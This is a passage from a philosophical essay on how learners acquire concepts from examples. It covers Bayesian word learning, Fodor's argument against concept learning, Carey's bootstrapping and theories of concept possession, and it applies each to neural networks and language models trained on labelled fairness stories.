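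One could also doubt that a second person is necessary. Someone alone on an island who bites into a wax apple may well discover that she was wrong. Davidson would reply that she has only had an unpleasant surprise, unless she can already think of her earlier state as a false belief. That seems right, but a mother's "no" may also be only an unpleasant surprise to a child who can't yet think about beliefs.

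### Reading the teacher's purpose

A learner who can tell what a teacher is trying to show her has a better chance of choosing the right concept. In "Natural pedagogy" (2009), the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that human infants are prepared from the start to learn from teachers. Adults often look a baby in the eye, say her name and speak in a sing-song voice before they show her something. They argue that babies take these signals to mean that someone is about to teach them something, and expect the lesson to be about a kind of thing rather than the particular object. A baby taught to open a box would then expect other boxes of that kind to open in the same way.

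Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) tested part of this theory on nine-month-olds. The babies watched films of an actress with an unfamiliar object. In some films she greeted the baby and pointed to the object, and in others she ignored the baby and reached for the object without getting it. After a short delay with the object hidden, the babies saw the same scene again, the object in a new place, or a different object in the old place. Babies tend to look longer at something unexpected. Those she had greeted looked longer when the object had changed, and those who had watched her reach looked longer when it had moved. The researchers concluded that communication leads babies to remember an object's identity at the expense of its location, and identity matters more for learning about the object's kind.

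Silverstein, Gliga, Westermann and Parise (2019) tried twice to replicate this result, changing the method the second time after discussing it with one of the original researchers. Both attempts failed, and their statistical analysis moderately supported there being no effect. The babies did look more at the actress's face when she addressed them and more at her hand when she reached. The signals clearly affected the babies' attention, but that is a much weaker effect than making them expect to learn about a kind.

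Another well-known result has a similar weakness. If an experimenter hides a toy several times in one place and then hides it in another, ten-month-olds often keep searching in the first place. Topál and colleagues (2008) found that babies made this mistake on 81 per cent of trials when the experimenter communicated with them in the usual way, and on 41 per cent when she didn't. Topál's team suggested that the babies had taken the game as a lesson about where such toys belong. Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009) replied that babies may remember locations less well when an adult is also giving them social signals, and showed that a computer model built on this assumption could reproduce the results.

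There is better evidence that somewhat older children use a speaker's attention. In a study by Dare Baldwin (1993), an experimenter named the toy she was looking at while the child was looking at a different one. Children of about 18 months usually checked where she was looking and attached the word to her toy. A learner that linked each word to whatever it was attending to itself would have attached the word to the wrong toy.

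Chad Engelland's *Ostension* (2014) argues that a child can learn words without a teacher. As Clavel Vázquez explains, Engelland defines ostension as a bodily movement that makes something jointly present to the people there, whether or not anyone meant to communicate. A father who reaches for the milk while talking to his wife shows their baby what he is talking about, and the baby learns by eavesdropping. Engelland holds that the baby perceives what her father wants rather than inferring it from his movements. Shared human wants, daily routines and repetition in different settings help her work out which feature of the scene goes with the word.

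David Macarthur's review of *Ostension* (2016) objects to the claim that such a child rarely needs correction. Engelland's son learned "milk" without being taught, then used it for all liquids, including water and urine. Engelland says the boy "rightly" overextended the word, because the adults had been talking about a liquid. Macarthur replies that the boy plainly misunderstood milk and that somebody needed to correct him. He also doubts that children must learn either by overhearing or by being taught, since they obviously do both. The example seems to favour Macarthur, because the boy understood the adults' purpose well enough to know they were talking about a drink, but not which drink.

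### What does a fixed dataset supply?

A network trained on the hundred stories has samples to learn from. Training strengthens whatever features help it predict the labels, which resembles Locke's abstraction. It is harder to say whether the network has a teacher.

The teacher chose the stories for a purpose, and a network that predicts her labels well must have learned something about how she judges. But the training program uses only the story and its label. If she chose story 37 to warn against a particular misunderstanding, the network's weights change exactly as they would if she had picked it at random. A pupil who asks why she chose it may learn more from the same story, and psychologists have worked out mathematically how much more.

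A large language model is in a better position, because its training text contains a great deal of teaching, such as parents explaining words to children and textbooks with labeled examples. The model could learn from these how people usually choose examples, and use this to interpret new ones. In this respect it resembles Engelland's eavesdropper. But Engelland's baby sees the milk and the hand that reaches for it, and shares the father's interest in drinking it. A model trained only on text has just the words, and can learn about people's wants only from what they have written.

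There is also a fairly strong case that a trained network receives correction. Every wrong prediction changes its weights, so it receives far more corrections than any child. A language model's training text also records people correcting one another and arguing about who was right. A model may learn a good deal from this about what counts as misusing a word.

But in supervised training, only the network is corrected. The teacher wrote her labels before the network made its first prediction, and she doesn't see its mistakes or choose her next story in response. So in Davidson's triangle, the network reacts to the teacher's responses but she never reacts to its responses. When the two disagree, the program always adjusts the network towards the teacher's label, even if she mislabelled the story. A child can object, "But you said it was fair when Tom did it!", and sometimes the adult has to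 admit that the child is right.

People do react to a language model once they use it. They treat its outputs as answers and promises, which looks very much like Williams's courtesy, and they tell it when it is wrong. These corrections can change what it says in the rest of the conversation, but they usually don't change its weights. Some developers also have people rate a model's answers and train it further on the ratings. This is closer to what Wittgenstein's teacher does when he lets the pupil go his way or holds him back, but it is no longer training on a fixed dataset. A developer might also notice that the model approved of the nurse's bonus and write ten new stories about effort to correct it. The developer would then be responding to this learner's mistake, as a parent does, though the model might be unable to tell that the new stories were a response to it.

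## Must a learner already have a concept in order to learn it from examples?

A developer who writes ten new stories about effort hopes the model will replace one idea of fairness with another. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning as testing hypotheses. The learner considers candidate concepts, checks each against the examples, and keeps the one that fits best. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody could get a new concept this way, because a learner can't test a hypothesis without already being able to think it. If he was right, examples only help learners choose among concepts they already have.

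### What three Dalmatians add to one

The usual mathematical version of hypothesis testing relies on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a set of examples *X*:

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) · P(*h*) / P(*X*)

P(*h*), the prior, is how probable the learner thought *h* was before seeing the examples. P(*X* | *h*), the likelihood, is how probable the examples would be if *h* were true. P(*X*) is the same for every hypothesis, so the learner can compare two hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood.

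Suppose a speaker of an unknown language points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean *Dalmatian* or *dog*. Both would still fit after a second and a third Dalmatian, so a learner who only crosses out wrong hypotheses would make no progress. But if "fep" means *dog*, it is odd that all three feps were Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this a suspicious coincidence and measure it with what they call the *size principle*. If the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers, and *h* covers |*h*| things, then each example that fits *h* had a probability of 1/|*h*|. For *n* such examples:

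P(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n*

Suppose the neighbourhood has 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and the learner gives the two hypotheses equal priors. One Dalmatian as an example has a likelihood of 1/10 if "fep" means *Dalmatian* and 1/100 if it means *dog*, so it favours *Dalmatian* by 10 to 1. Three Dalmatians have likelihoods of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so they favour *Dalmatian* by 1,000 to 1.

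Real learners may well start with unequal priors, since adults tend to expect a new word to name a middle-sized category like *dog*. If a learner starts out thinking *dog* is 20 times as likely as *Dalmatian*, she still favours *dog* by 2 to 1 after seeing one Dalmatian, but favours *Dalmatian* by 50 to 1 after seeing three. To decide whether a poodle is a fep, she adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include poodles. That total is two in three after one Dalmatian and about one in fifty after three.

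The result depends on how the speaker chose the examples. Suppose he picks objects at random from everything in the neighbourhood and then says whether each is a fep. The word's meaning doesn't affect which objects he picks, so three Dalmatians are equally likely on either hypothesis. With equal priors, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many Dalmatians he picks. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) calls this *weak sampling*, and uses *strong sampling* for cases where the speaker picks examples from the concept itself. Training a network to predict labels amounts to assuming weak sampling, because the training takes no account of how the teacher chose the stories.

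The size principle also needs a good prior, so the learner still needs an inductive bias. If she gave every possible set of objects the same prior, her best hypothesis would always be the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples, so she would never call a new animal a fep.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people treat three examples differently from one. They asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke another language pick out objects he wanted. The students saw one or three photographs labelled with a word from his language, like "fep", and then chose the other objects it named from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76 per cent of the other things in the same everyday category, such as a Labrador. After three nearly identical examples, they chose only 16 per cent. After three different kinds of dog, the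 figure rose to 91 per cent, so more examples didn't simply make the students more cautious.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people who saw three examples responded differently because they had heard the word three times. They used a set of toys with 36 three- and four-year-olds. For some children the experimenter labelled one toy three times, and for others she labelled three similar toys once each. Children who saw one toy extended the word to 40 per cent of the other toys in the everyday category, while those who saw three extended it to 6 per cent. A learner that only links words to visible features should respond almost the same way in both cases.

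In a related study, they varied who chose the examples. When the experimenter picked three similar objects, adults and children applied the word narrowly. When learners picked the second and third objects themselves, they applied it more broadly, although they saw nearly the same objects with the same labels. The mathematics predicts this difference, because someone who doesn't yet know what a word means can't be choosing examples from the things it refers to.

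The model's close fit to the students' choices is less impressive than it looks, because Xu and Tenenbaum built its hypotheses from similarity ratings that the students gave after the word task, based on the features that had mattered to them in that task. Lewis and Frank (2018) reproduced the basic effect but found that it was sensitive to the order of the trials. In the original experiment with students, the trials with one example always came first.

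### When a teacher picks the examples

Teachers seldom pick examples of a concept at random. Someone explaining *dog* will probably choose a few very different dogs. Shafto and colleagues treat teaching as two linked problems. The teacher chooses examples that will lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner works out which concept would have made a helpful teacher choose those examples.

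In a simple version of this idea, the teacher shows only one of the 100 dogs, and the priors are again equal. A learner who assumes strong sampling would give *dog* a probability of 1/11 after seeing a Dalmatian and 1 after seeing a poodle. A teacher who means *dog* can work this out. If she is therefore 11 times as likely to pick any given non-Dalmatian as any given Dalmatian, she picks a particular Dalmatian with a probability of 1/1,000, while a teacher who means *Dalmatian* picks it with a probability of 1/10. For a learner who expects teachers to behave like this, a single Dalmatian favours *Dalmatian* by 100 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 under strong sampling.

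Shafto and colleagues tested their model with "teaching games", in which people chose examples to teach a concept and also interpreted examples that a teacher had chosen. They report that the model predicted people's behaviour well for three different sorts of concept. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) describes a more realistic case, in which people taught regular expressions, which are patterns that match only certain strings of characters. The examples people chose came in clusters. They were not independent of one another and their order mattered, although most learning algorithms assume otherwise. As a proof of concept, the researchers adapted an existing algorithm to take into account how the teacher chooses examples.

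This extra information is only as reliable as the learner's assumptions about the teacher. If the teacher showed a Dalmatian because no other dog was available, a learner who assumes the choice was deliberate will be more confident than one who doesn't, and more likely to be wrong.

### Fodor's circle

The students in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments could already tell a Dalmatian from a poodle. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge this, and treat word learning as mapping words onto concepts that learners mostly have already. They add that these concepts needn't be innate, and that they tested only which things people took a word to cover. Their experiments show how people learn what a new word like "fep" means, but not how anyone first gets the concept *Dalmatian*.

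Fodor argued, beginning with *The Language of Thought* (1975), that nobody can acquire a new concept by testing hypotheses. Suppose a child learns the concept *C*, and a word for it, from examples. At some point she must consider the right hypothesis, that the word applies to all and only the things that are *C*. To consider it, she must be able to represent something as being *C*, so she already has the concept and can't have acquired it by testing the hypothesis. She has learned only that the word goes with that concept, which Fodor called "belief fixation".

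In Bayesian terms, a hypothesis that the learner can't consider effectively has a prior of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero, so examples can shift probability among the hypotheses the learner can already consider but can't add a new one.

Fodor accepted that people might come to have concepts they once lacked, for example through a blow on the head or brain surgery. He didn't count this as learning, because learning requires a rational connection between the evidence and what the learner gets from it. In 1981 he argued that most concepts we express with a single word, including *carburettor*, have no simpler concepts as parts. He argued that they must therefore be innate, in the sense that experience can trigger them but can't teach them. "I am not convinced myself," he added. By 2008 he was more confident, and called the idea of concept learning confused.

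Hardly anyone believes that babies are born with the concept *carburettor*. Hilary Putnam objected that, to give us such concepts, evolution would have had to anticipate every future environment. That is a good reason to think Fodor's argument contains a mistake, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

### Putting concepts together

A learner may not have a concept until she has put it together from simpler ones. A child who has the concepts *small*, *red* and *or* can form the hypothesis that a "dax" is anything small or red, even if she has never thought of that category. In Jeffrey Siskind's (1996) model of word learning, the learner can build *lift* from simpler parts, defining it as causing something to go up.

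In 1981 Fodor allowed that this could be a form of learning. A mind might hold a new combination purely as a hypothesis, and make it available for memory and reasoning only once the evidence supported it. He withdrew this concession in 2008. He argued that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept *green or triangular*, and that a learner has to think of something that way to test the hypothesis.

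The answer depends largely on what it means to say that a learner "can" construct a concept. The earlier example with four yes-or-no features of a division allowed 65,536 possible concepts, all of which can be defined using *and*, *or* and *not*. If being able to construct a concept is the same as having it, then anyone who has concepts of those four features has all 65,536, even though she would need about 18 hours to think of each for one second. Deigan (2022) gives a reason for a stricter standard. Some learners generate hypotheses partly at random and might take a very long time to find the same one twice. Deigan argues that such a learner doesn't have a concept until she can return to it reliably, for instance because she has labeled it.

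Fodor could reply that the learner gets the concept when she first forms the hypothesis, before any test. But examples can also guide which hypotheses she forms. Suppose a learner first thinks that a fair division is one with equal shares, and then sees a fair division with unequal shares that everyone had agreed to. She changes her idea to "equal or agreed". The example gave her a good reason to form the new concept, so it seems right to say she learned it.

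This only helps with concepts that have other concepts as parts, and Fodor had good evidence that most don't. For example, painting something isn't just covering its surface with paint, because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders doesn't paint them. Adding that a person has to do the covering doesn't fix the definition, because a painter who dips her brush in the pot covers the brush with paint but doesn't paint it.

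### A mechanism that keeps track of dogs

Laurence and Margolis suggested in 2002 that a child could learn a concept without testing any hypothesis about what it applies to. They began with Fodor's own theory of content, in which a mental symbol means *dog* roughly because dogs cause it to occur. Something must maintain this connection, such as a person's knowledge of how dogs look, which Margolis calls a *sustaining mechanism*. If having the concept requires only the connection, a child who acquires the mechanism acquires the concept.

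On their account, the child meets an animal with an unfamiliar shape and creates a new mental symbol for it. She applies the symbol to other things of that shape and assumes that they share some hidden nature. So she will stop applying it to something that turns out to be a toy, but keep applying it to a dog that has lost a leg. She learns what dogs look like, and she can represent their shape without already having the concept *dog*.

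This seems to escape the circle. Fodor himself proposed something similar in 2008. He suggested that people learn a stereotype and their brains then produce the matching concept. He denied that the second step was learning, and called it "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". But if a child who sees dogs gets *dog* and a child who sees swans gets *swan*, the concept depends on the examples, so the process seems more like learning than like a blow on the head.

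Laurence and Margolis offered the account as a sketch for natural kinds, whose members often look alike and share an inner nature. It also requires the child to begin with the idea that things have hidden natures. The account is harder to extend to other concepts. Fair divisions, for example, don't have a typical shape, so a child would need some other mechanism to keep track of them.

### Learning what "seven" means

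Susan Carey offers a more detailed case in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Many two-year-olds can recite the first few number words without knowing what they mean. Such a child hands over one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for two or five. Some months later she learns what "two" means, and then "three". Then, often at age three or four, she works out how counting gives the size of a set, and can hand over six or seven toys.

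According to Carey, the child begins with two abilities, neither of which includes the concept *seven*. The child can keep track of sets of up to three or four objects, and she can recite the number words in order, though they mean little to her yet. Once she has matched the first few words to small sets, she notices that each next word goes with one more object. She extends this pattern to the rest of the list, and "seven" comes to mean one more than six. Carey calls this process *Quinian bootstrapping* and holds that it gives the child a concept she could not express before.

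Georges Rey (2014) replied that the child must already have been able to represent the pattern, or she couldn't have extended it. He accepts that bootstrapping changes which concepts she can use, but denies that it changes which ones her mind could in principle express. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) raised a different objection, that the first few number words also fit a system that starts again after some larger number, as the hours do on a clock. The child needs some bias towards a list that keeps going, much as Kripke's adder needed something to rule out *quus*.

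Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) built a computer model of this kind of learning. They gave it operations on small sets, a way to move to the next word in the list, and the ability to apply a rule repeatedly. The model used Bayes' rule to test combinations of these, and learned the number words in roughly the stages that children go through. This somewhat supports Carey's description of how the learning proceeds. It also supports Rey, since the operations the model started with could express the rule for counting before it received any number words.

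Carey thinks Rey's sense of "having" a concept is empty. If people have every concept they could ever express, then even someone who thinks babies are born with no ideas would have to agree that every concept is innate.

### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, take this distinction further by separating what a system could express from what it actively represents. They argue that we learn very little from the first, because some very simple systems can express any computation. One of them, called Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for recolouring each square according to its own colour and its neighbours'. With the right starting row, and enough space and time, it can compute anything a computer can. If the mind is equally powerful, and if concepts are computations, then the mind could in principle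 express any concept. Acquiring a concept must therefore be something other than becoming able to express it.

Rule 110 also suggests how *paint* could have parts even though nobody can define it. A letter on a screen is made of bits, not smaller letters. A concept might likewise be made of simpler computations that aren't concepts and that we have no words for.

Both of those conditions are doubtful, and actual minds have limited space and time. Rule and Piantadosi think that such limits make real concept learning possible. A thinker who can combine at most five symbols at once can't form a concept that requires six. But if she groups three of the symbols under one new symbol and the other three under another, she can express the concept with two symbols. Psychologists call this *chunking*, and it lets her think something she couldn't think before. Fodor allowed that changes in memory and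 the like might have this effect, but he considered them theoretically uninteresting and based his argument on a mind without limits. Since children's minds are limited, it is hard to see why we should accept his conclusion about them.

Rule and Piantadosi then propose that having a concept is a matter of degree, and they illustrate this with word processors. They estimate that the text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits, where one *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A program with only a keyboard can produce the book if the user types all of it. Another program might have a single button that prints the whole text. A third might have 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and the user would have to supply about 57 bits to pick the right order out of 19! possible ones. With a button for each of about 4,850 sentences,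 the user would have to supply about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but this is the natural logarithm of the number of orders, and a count in bits needs the logarithm to base 2.) All four programs can produce the book, but they differ in how much of it they already contain.

For a concept *c*, let T(*c*) be the total information needed to specify it, and let R(*c*) be the information that a particular learner still has to extract from her surroundings in order to represent it. Then:

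degree of possession of *c* = T(*c*) − R(*c*)

The program with sentence buttons has about 91 per cent of *The Hobbit*. Someone who has never heard of a carburettor would need a class on car repair to represent one, while a mechanic would need only a hint. R(*c*) can be larger than T(*c*) if a learner's existing ideas interfere, as ordinary ideas of space and time perhaps do for someone learning about relativity.

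Rule and Piantadosi argue that belief fixation therefore counts as concept learning. In a Bayesian learner, the information needed to select a hypothesis is −log₂ of its probability. The learner who at first thinks *dog* 20 times as likely as *Dalmatian* gives *Dalmatian* a probability of 1/21, so she needs about 4.4 bits to select it. After she sees three Dalmatians, its probability is 50/51, and she needs about 0.03 bits.

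This last step is less convincing. Suppose the speaker now calls a poodle a fep. The probability that "fep" means *Dalmatian* falls to zero, and the information needed to select that hypothesis becomes infinite, but the learner can still think about Dalmatians as well as before. Rule and Piantadosi hold that possession depends on context, so they could answer that she has lost the concept only as a meaning for "fep". But that is a fact about the word, and Fodor thought she could learn only facts about the word. Their measure works better for changes like chunking, which make a concept easier to call up for any purpose.

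It also leaves out what a learner can do with a representation once she has it. The program with one button contains nearly all of *The Hobbit* but can't answer a question about Bilbo. This is only an analogy, but a learner might similarly be able to call up a representation of fair divisions easily without being able to draw any conclusions from it.

### What is in a network before training?

In 1950, Alan Turing raised a version of this puzzle by asking how a learning machine's rules can change if they must describe how it will react to anything that could happen to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network, the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) and the training procedure stay fixed while the weights change. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute one function from inputs to outputs,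 so the architecture determines which functions are possible before training starts. Rule and Piantadosi point out that training selects among options that were there from the beginning, just as Bayes' rule does.

Some architectures can express many more concepts than others. A single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 concepts possible with the same four yes-or-no features. It can compute "equal or agreed", but no weights will make it compute "equal or agreed, but not both". If the engineer inserts a layer of 16 such units, the network can compute any of the 65,536 concepts, given the right weights. Before training, this larger network can express both the teacher's concept of fairness and its exact opposite, but it would be strange to say that it already had either concept.

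Fodor's circle doesn't fit a network very well. A learner who compares hypotheses has to represent the right one before she can confirm it. A network has one setting of its weights at a time, which computes one function, and the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss without comparing all the other possible settings. The network can therefore arrive at the right function without having represented it earlier. Fodor might say that this is too mechanical to count as learning, but the result depends on the examples in an orderly way, since each label pushes the weights towards functions that predict it.

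Training can also produce something that works like a new concept. As Otsuka explains, deep networks represent each input as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a *latent space*. Training tends to place similar inputs close together, and one can think of a concept as a cluster in this space. The numbers needn't be concepts themselves, so a concept of this kind would have parts that aren't concepts.

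For a network, then, the puzzle is mostly about where it gets the information to pick out the right function. A label of "fair" or "unfair" carries at most one bit. In the small example, ten labels supply ten of the 16 bits needed to pick out one concept. The labels on the hundred stories carry at most 100 bits. If separating *fair* from every other function the network could compute takes more than that, the rest has to come from the network's inductive bias or from earlier training.

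If a large language model has already learned most of what it needs from ordinary text, the hundred stories only have to indicate which of its existing ideas the teacher means. Fodor's account seems wrong about how children get their concepts, but it could be roughly right about this kind of fine-tuning. Teaching the model a value that people had never written about might take far more than a hundred stories.

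## What must a learner be able to do to count as having a concept?

People who rely on a learner need a way to check that it has a concept, regardless of how it got the concept. The teacher of the hundred stories could try more new cases, ask what follows from a verdict of "unfair", or tell the learner that a verdict was wrong and see how it responds. Different philosophical accounts of concept possession call for different checks. They range from the least demanding, which requires only correct sorting, something a pigeon can do, to the most demanding, which requires a thinker who can answer for her judgments.

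### Telling trees from everything else

In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and two colleagues reported that pigeons could tell photographs with trees from photographs without them. Some took this as evidence that the pigeons had the concept *tree*. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, quotes a reply by Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, who argue that we can teach someone to pick out distributors from other car engine parts by their shape, but we wouldn't say she had the concept of a distributor, because she may have no idea that it sends current to the spark plugs.

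Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed informational semantics, a more careful version of the idea that a concept depends on a reliable link with the world. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, defines it as the view that a concept's content consists entirely of lawful relations between mind and world. On this view, a symbol in someone's head represents dogs because dogs reliably cause it, much as smoke indicates fire.

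The difficulty is explaining mistakes. If a fox at dusk also causes the symbol, perhaps the symbol means *dog or fox at dusk*, and the person who applied it to the fox was right. Fodor's answer was that foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would go on causing it even if foxes didn't.

Suppose the learner that approved of the nurse's bonus answers "fair" to fair divisions only because most of them are equal. The link between its answer and fairness then depends on the link between its answer and equality, so by Fodor's test the answer represents equality. The learner made no mistake about the nurse, because it wasn't representing fairness.

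On this view, having a concept takes little more than having its content. A thinker needs a symbol with the right link to the world and the ability to think with it. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, says that to have the concept *dog* is to be able to think about dogs "as such". Someone who can think of them only as Granny's favourite animals doesn't have the concept. What the thinker knows about dogs, or can do with them, is not part of having it.

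Fodor therefore rejects sorting as a standard for having a concept. If all dogs bark and nothing else does, a person could sort dogs perfectly using only the concept *barker*. We could ask what she would do with a silent dog, but some pairs of concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. A closed figure with three straight sides always has three angles, so no drawing could show whether a learner was sorting by *three-sided* or by *three-angled*. Sorting shows that someone has a concept only if she sorts *according to that concept*, so we would already have to know that she has it.

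### Thinking the same thing about something else

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint*, under which someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that a representation must combine freely in this way to count as a concept.

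A learner that has a concept should be able to apply it to other things it can think about. Suppose a woman can think that Anna is tired and that Ben is late. If she couldn't even wonder whether Ben is tired, we would doubt that her thought about Anna contained the concept *tired*. She might only have a single response to Anna when Anna is tired, with no parts she could use in other thoughts. Similarly, a learner that has the concept *unfair* and can think about its teacher's marking should be able to consider whether the marking is unfair. A network that can only attach one of two labels to a story about dividing things can't do this.

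The constraint also helps explain why sorting abilities make poor concepts. The abilities to recognise good examples in good conditions often don't combine the way concepts do. Fodor invents a species called the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, so a person could be good at recognising both and still have no idea how to spot a night-flying bluebird. But anyone who has the concepts *blue*, *bird* and *flies at night* can think about one.

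The usual objection is that the constraint is too strong. "The number seven is tired" seems to make no sense, so most versions cover only a suitable range of things, which somebody then has to specify. Elisabeth Camp has argued that we should drop this restriction on range, because people can understand such sentences and even draw conclusions from them. Peter Carruthers argues that insects have concepts, using a weaker constraint on which a concept must combine with some others but not necessarily all. *The generality of particular thought* also argues against Evans's strong version and for a weaker one.

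A weaker constraint seems enough for a test. The more subjects a learner can apply *unfair* to, the less likely it is to be responding only to a familiar kind of story. But the constraint only covers which thoughts a learner can have, so a learner could meet it and still be wrong about whether a tax, a queue and an exam are unfair.

### The rules for "and"

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) tries to say, for each concept, exactly what a thinker must do to have it. He calls this the concept's *possession condition*, and holds that a concept has no further nature beyond what a correct account of grasping it would settle. His best-known example is *and*. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the condition. A thinker has the concept if she has some concept *C* for which she finds these three kinds of inference "primitively compelling", and does so because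 they have these forms:

- from *p* and *q* as separate premises, infer *p C q*
- from *p C q*, infer *p*
- from *p C q*, infer *q*

An inference is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling, hasn't worked it out from other premises or principles, and needn't treat its correctness as depending on anything else. For example, someone who infers "It's raining" from "It's cold and it's raining" doesn't look up a rule first and wouldn't know what further evidence to ask for.

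Peacocke then needs to show that these habits give *C* the meaning of "and". He says *C* stands for whatever function makes the three inferences preserve truth. The first inference requires *p C q* to be true when *p* and *q* are both true. The second requires it to be false whenever *p* is false, and the third requires it to be false whenever *q* is false. These requirements cover all four combinations of true and false for *p* and *q*, and give the ordinary truth table for "and".

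The requirement excludes some sets of rules. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. The first allows one to infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and the second allows one to infer *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". If *p* is true and *q* is false, the first rule makes "*p* tonk *q*" true and the second makes it false. No function satisfies both rules, so a thinker who found them compelling would not thereby have a concept.

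Fodor objects that the phrase "because they have these forms" could mean two things. If the form of the inference is the thinker's *reason* for accepting it, she must recognise that a thought has the form "*p* and *q*", and it is hard to see how she could do that without already having the concept *and*. If the form only *causes* her to accept it, the condition is not circular, but a reflex might satisfy it. Peacocke wanted something between a reason and a reflex. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) also argues that his account is circular, and doubts that primitively compelling inferences are psychologically real.

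The example is also unusually easy because, as Ludwig points out, the truth table exhausts what "and" means. Peacocke's condition for *red* includes the judgments a thinker is disposed to make when she sees something red. Nobody has a comparable list for *unfair*. The inference from "this division is unfair" to "somebody has grounds for complaint" is a plausible candidate, but one would still have to show that everyone who has the concept must find it compelling.

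### What the parrot doesn't know

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom require a learner to grasp a wider range of inferences. Brandom's parrot fails this standard because it doesn't know what follows from "That's red", for example that the thing is coloured.

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, also makes the point with a human example. Suppose someone gives you a wand that lights up when you point it at something "grivey". It lights up for loudspeakers, doorknobs and cats, but not for microphones, window shades or dogs. You can now apply the word without making mistakes, but you don't know what you have learned about a cat when you find that it is grivey. Now suppose you find coloured stickers on the boxes in an attic and learn that the owner wants to throw away those with red ones. When you see a red sticker, you know that the owner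 wants to throw that box away. Brandom calls the first kind of classification *labelling* and the second *describing*. A description has consequences, which may be further judgments or actions.

Robert Brandom borrows from Michael Dummett the idea that a concept has two sides, the circumstances in which one should apply it and the consequences of applying it. Both matter because two claims can be appropriate in the same circumstances but have different consequences. Anyone entitled to say "I will write a book about Hegel" is also entitled to say "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel", but only the first claim implies that the book will be written.

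Brandom uses this to criticise Dretske and Fodor, whose theories he regards as refined accounts of sorting. In his view, a learner whose responses are learned rather than innate may still be only labelling things, not describing them. If it learns to detect complicated combinations of features, it gains only compound labels. If he is right, a network that used very subtle features to sort a million stories as the teacher would might be no closer to having the concept *unfair* than one that sorted a hundred.

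Another of his examples suggests a more specific test: whether the learner can use a concept without applying it. A person who says "If Frege is correct, then conceptual content depends on inferential consequences" uses the concept *correct* without saying that Frege is correct. A learner with the concept *unfair* should be able to understand "If this rota is unfair, we should change it" without taking it as a claim that the rota is unfair.

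The standard is demanding because inferences lead to other concepts, which have inferences of their own. Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, argues that saying "This is green" in front of green things, even in good light, isn't enough to have the concept *green*. The speaker must also know that the light is right for judging colours, so she needs "a whole battery of concepts" to have *green*. One might object that nobody could then acquire a first concept. Sellars accepts that a child builds up habits of response gradually over a long time, but denies that each habit is already a concept.

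### Which inferences belong to the concept?

Someone who thinks that inferences make up a concept should be able to say which ones. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine attacked the distinction between truths that hold because of what words mean and those that hold because of how the world is. If he was right, there is no principled distinction between inferences that make up the concept *dog* and the rest of our beliefs about dogs.

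Fodor's *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, shows how hard it is to choose which inferences a concept requires. A person who has the concept *dog* can usually infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but she could have the concept without ever having thought about dog baths. Even "dogs are animals", which looks more essential, may not be required. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that the creatures we had been calling dogs were Martian robots all along. People would then presumably say that dogs weren't animals, and they would still be talking about dogs.

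Fodor thinks it would be absurd to say that every inference counts toward having a concept. No two people accept all the same inferences about anything, so no two people would share a concept. Two sisters arguing about whether a will is unfair could not actually disagree, because each would be talking about something different.

A more promising answer is that a thinker needs *enough* of the usual inferences, but no particular one. Fodor rejects this too, because he thinks no one can explain what makes two concepts similar without relying on some concepts being the same. That is a problem for a theory of what concepts are, but much less of one for testing a learner. In *Unpacking a dog*, Fodor says that people who have the concept *dog* thereby have all sorts of capacities that other people lack. These capacities can be good evidence of the concept even if none of them defines it, just as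 a doctor can diagnose measles from a group of symptoms, none of which is always present.

### Answering for what one says

The most demanding standard requires a learner to be answerable for its judgments. A learner could draw the right conclusions from "unfair" and still fall short of this by treating its verdicts as mere outputs. Brandom holds that people who claim something commit themselves to it, and that others may ask what entitles them to that commitment. Someone who says a rota is unfair, for example, is committed to saying that it gives someone too much or too little. She should give a reason if a colleague asks for one, and withdraw the claim if she finds that the person with the extra shifts had asked for them.

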